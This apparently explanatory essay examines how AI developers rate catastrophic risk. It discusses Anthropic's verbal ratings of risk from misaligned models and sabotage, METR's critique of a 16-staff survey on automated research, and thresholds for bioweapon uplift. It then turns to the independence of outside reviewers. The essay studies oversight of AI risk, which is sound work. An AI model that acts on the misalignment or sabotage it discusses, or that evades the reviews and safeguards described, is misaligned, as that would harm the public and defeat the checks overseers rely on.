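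The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that remains after mitigation. It splits the main part of this risk into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and from unknown misalignment that would appear in only a few. Each part is the probability that the misalignment occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents.

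Anthropic's assessment is structured like a risk model, but it uses words instead of numbers. For unknown misalignment across many situations, it calls a severe case "very unlikely" and says the harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. One reader might take that as a 0.1% chance with 20% of the harm unprevented, and another as a 5% chance with half of it unprevented. Both readings fit Anthropic's wording, but multiplying the two numbers gives 0.02% for the first reader and 2.5% for the second, which is 125 times higher.

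Anthropic argues that its experience with earlier models makes severe, widespread misalignment unlikely in the new ones. As with the utility's vendor, this inference depends on how closely the new systems resemble the old ones, which is getting harder to measure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company as saying it is less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

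### From "very low" to "low"

In August Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain.

If the rating describes a credence, that added uncertainty is a real increase in risk. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 2% if it isn't. With 90% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 0.2%. With 80% confidence, it is about 0.4%, even though the argument is the same and no new danger has appeared.

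thezvi also noticed that "very low" was never really available. One component, the risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately, already had a rating of "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. With numbers, anyone adding up the column would have caught this.

He didn't think "very low", "low" and "medium" had strict definitions, and he would have been inclined to choose "medium" himself. Without definitions, it is hard to tell whether he and Anthropic disagree about the risk or only about the word.

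Anthropic also revised one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low". Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that filters against bioweapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, over about eleven months. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but outsiders can't tell whether the missing filters raised its estimate by a tenth or by a factor of ten.

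### When a developer reaches its own limits

Anthropic uses numerical thresholds for what its models can do, and two of them show how much judgement is still needed after a number is set.

In one trial, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic reports that those who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, give or take 13 points, while those who had only the internet scored 25%. The score was about 2.5 times as high with the model, below the threshold of 2.8 for stronger protections, but at the top of the margin of error it would have been about 3 times as high. Anthropic applied the stronger protections because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

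The second threshold was for automated research. A score below 0.6 on a set of research tasks would have ruled out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The designer of the tasks had chosen 0.6 by judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, but Anthropic concluded from other evidence that it was not at that level.

In one case the company acted as though the model had crossed a threshold that it hadn't, and in the other the model crossed the threshold without the usual consequence. Both decisions may well have been right, but thezvi expects developers in general to change a threshold, or find a way around it, when crossing it looks harmless. A utility that sets its own 1% limit would face the same temptation if the panel's estimate were 1.17%.

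No other developer seems to have published a similar set of company-wide ratings since August. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed one kind of misalignment risk, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participating, but it covers an earlier period. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI could make that decision without estimating the probability of an attack.

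### A survey of 16 staff

After Claude Opus 4.6 passed the 0.6 mark, Anthropic based its case on automated research mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Participants judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic wrote that none believed the model met the threshold.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the survey in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Its main objection was that the lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 49% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a million. All five of the utility's experts would also have chosen that answer. METR recommended adding a "<1%" option or letting people write in any percentage.

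The survey's wording may also have influenced people. It opened by telling staff that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model needed a higher safety level, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR already doubted that people are calibrated about how much AI affects their work, because of its research on developers' productivity.

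Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure.

Checking only the high answers lowers the result even without pressure. Suppose two of the five people with high answers had misread the question, and so had two of the eleven with low ones. Checking only the five high answers would leave three, whereas checking all 16 would still leave five because the corrections would cancel out. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no".

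Even a perfect survey about AI replacing researchers would also have missed part of the risk. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR concluded that the survey was little evidence about the overall risk, and that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the survey. It accepted "very low" because the model seemed unable to do this kind of research in METR's own tests, and because there was no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field after months of public use. In a separate review of Anthropic's sabotage assessment, METR (2026) agreed with "very low but not negligible" and again gave some weight to the weeks of public use without a major incident.

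That is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but nobody has it before the release. The utility's board has to decide before the handover, so it would have to rely on tests, drills and opinions. Opinions from a survey like Anthropic's would add very little.

### Words or numbers

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR also agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low. But METR thinks the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, whereas Anthropic had judged that they had not. Thezvi quotes that threshold as a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automated research.

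The disagreement is visible only because the threshold is a number. The two organisations might disagree just as much about the risk itself without knowing it, since both could call it "low" when one means 0.01% and the other 1%. This seems the best reason to ask experts for numbers, even rough ones. At the utility, all five experts might have called the outage "unlikely", and the board would never have learned that one of them thought it fifty times as likely as another did.

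Readers can also check probabilities, at least those for the claims the main estimate depends on, much as the utility could score its experts on the drills. If Anthropic had published a probability in February that its bioweapon filters covered all the traffic they were supposed to, anyone could have scored it in August. A developer that published 20 such probabilities in every report would soon build a track record on questions close to the ones that matter.

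Sceptics complain that a precise figure suggests knowledge nobody has, which is the argument for describing the risk in words. Anthropic's staff also had no consensus on automated research, so a single figure would have depended on the rule used to combine their estimates, which most readers would never hear about.

This is a good argument against publishing one number, but not for choosing words over a range. If Anthropic's staff disagree, the company could publish their lowest, middle and highest estimates. These would imply less precision than an average and still give readers more information than "very low", which can also suggest more agreement than there is.

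EFSA, the European food safety agency, defines probability words by numerical ranges. On its scale, "unlikely" means 10% to 33%, and the lowest category, "almost impossible", means 0% to 1%. The definitions stop people from reading their own meaning into the words, but the scale is too coarse for rare disasters. It would put 1 in 200 and 1 in 10 million in the same category, though few people would want to treat them alike if the harm were a pandemic. A scale for AI risk would need categories that each cover about a factor of ten, down to perhaps 1 in a million.

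A developer that published a 0.5% chance of catastrophe would attract headlines and perhaps lawsuits, while one that called the risk "very low" would attract much less attention. As long as the law accepts either, most companies will probably describe the risk in words rather than publish a number.

### Who chooses the experts

The organiser of a panel can get the answer they want by choosing the experts, even if every expert answers honestly. If the utility's vendor had picked the experts and left out the one who said 10%, the linear pool would have been 0.93% instead of 2.74%, the median 0.75% and the logarithmic pool 0.67%. The agent would then have met the 1% limit under every rule.

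This could happen even if the vendor meant well, because people invite experts they know and respect, who tend to share their views. In Anthropic's survey, the experts were also employees with a stake in the company's success. They knew the model better than almost anyone outside the company, which is a good reason to include them but doesn't justify asking only employees.

Outside review helps, though the developer often controls that too. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review. It had the same power over the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which was based solely on the company's own report. Anthropic removed nothing from either review. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the August report's method but affirmed that the risk was low.

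A veto can distort the record even if the developer never uses it, because reviewers may soften a draft to get it published. METR had some protection in May because Anthropic let it say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. In November, Anthropic could redact the review but not block it. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern, but METR also described much of the evidence as open to several interpretations, and outsiders can't check which one is right.

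Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit.

The May review is evidence against the bleakest version of this, because METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and Anthropic let it publish that criticism. But METR has accepted the company's overall conclusion in every one of these reviews. A good reviewer would do that if the risk really was low, and a reviewer with too many friends at the company might do it too, so we can't tell from the agreement alone which kind of reviewer METR is.

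For the utility, the simplest remedy is to take the choice of panel away from the vendor. The regulator could draw the panel from names put forward by the vendor, the control-room staff and the utility's insurer, which would lose money if the estimate were too low. The vendor could still pay for the panel. The regulator would fix the questions and the pooling rule beforehand and publish all five answers, the reasons for them, and the names of anyone nominated but not invited.
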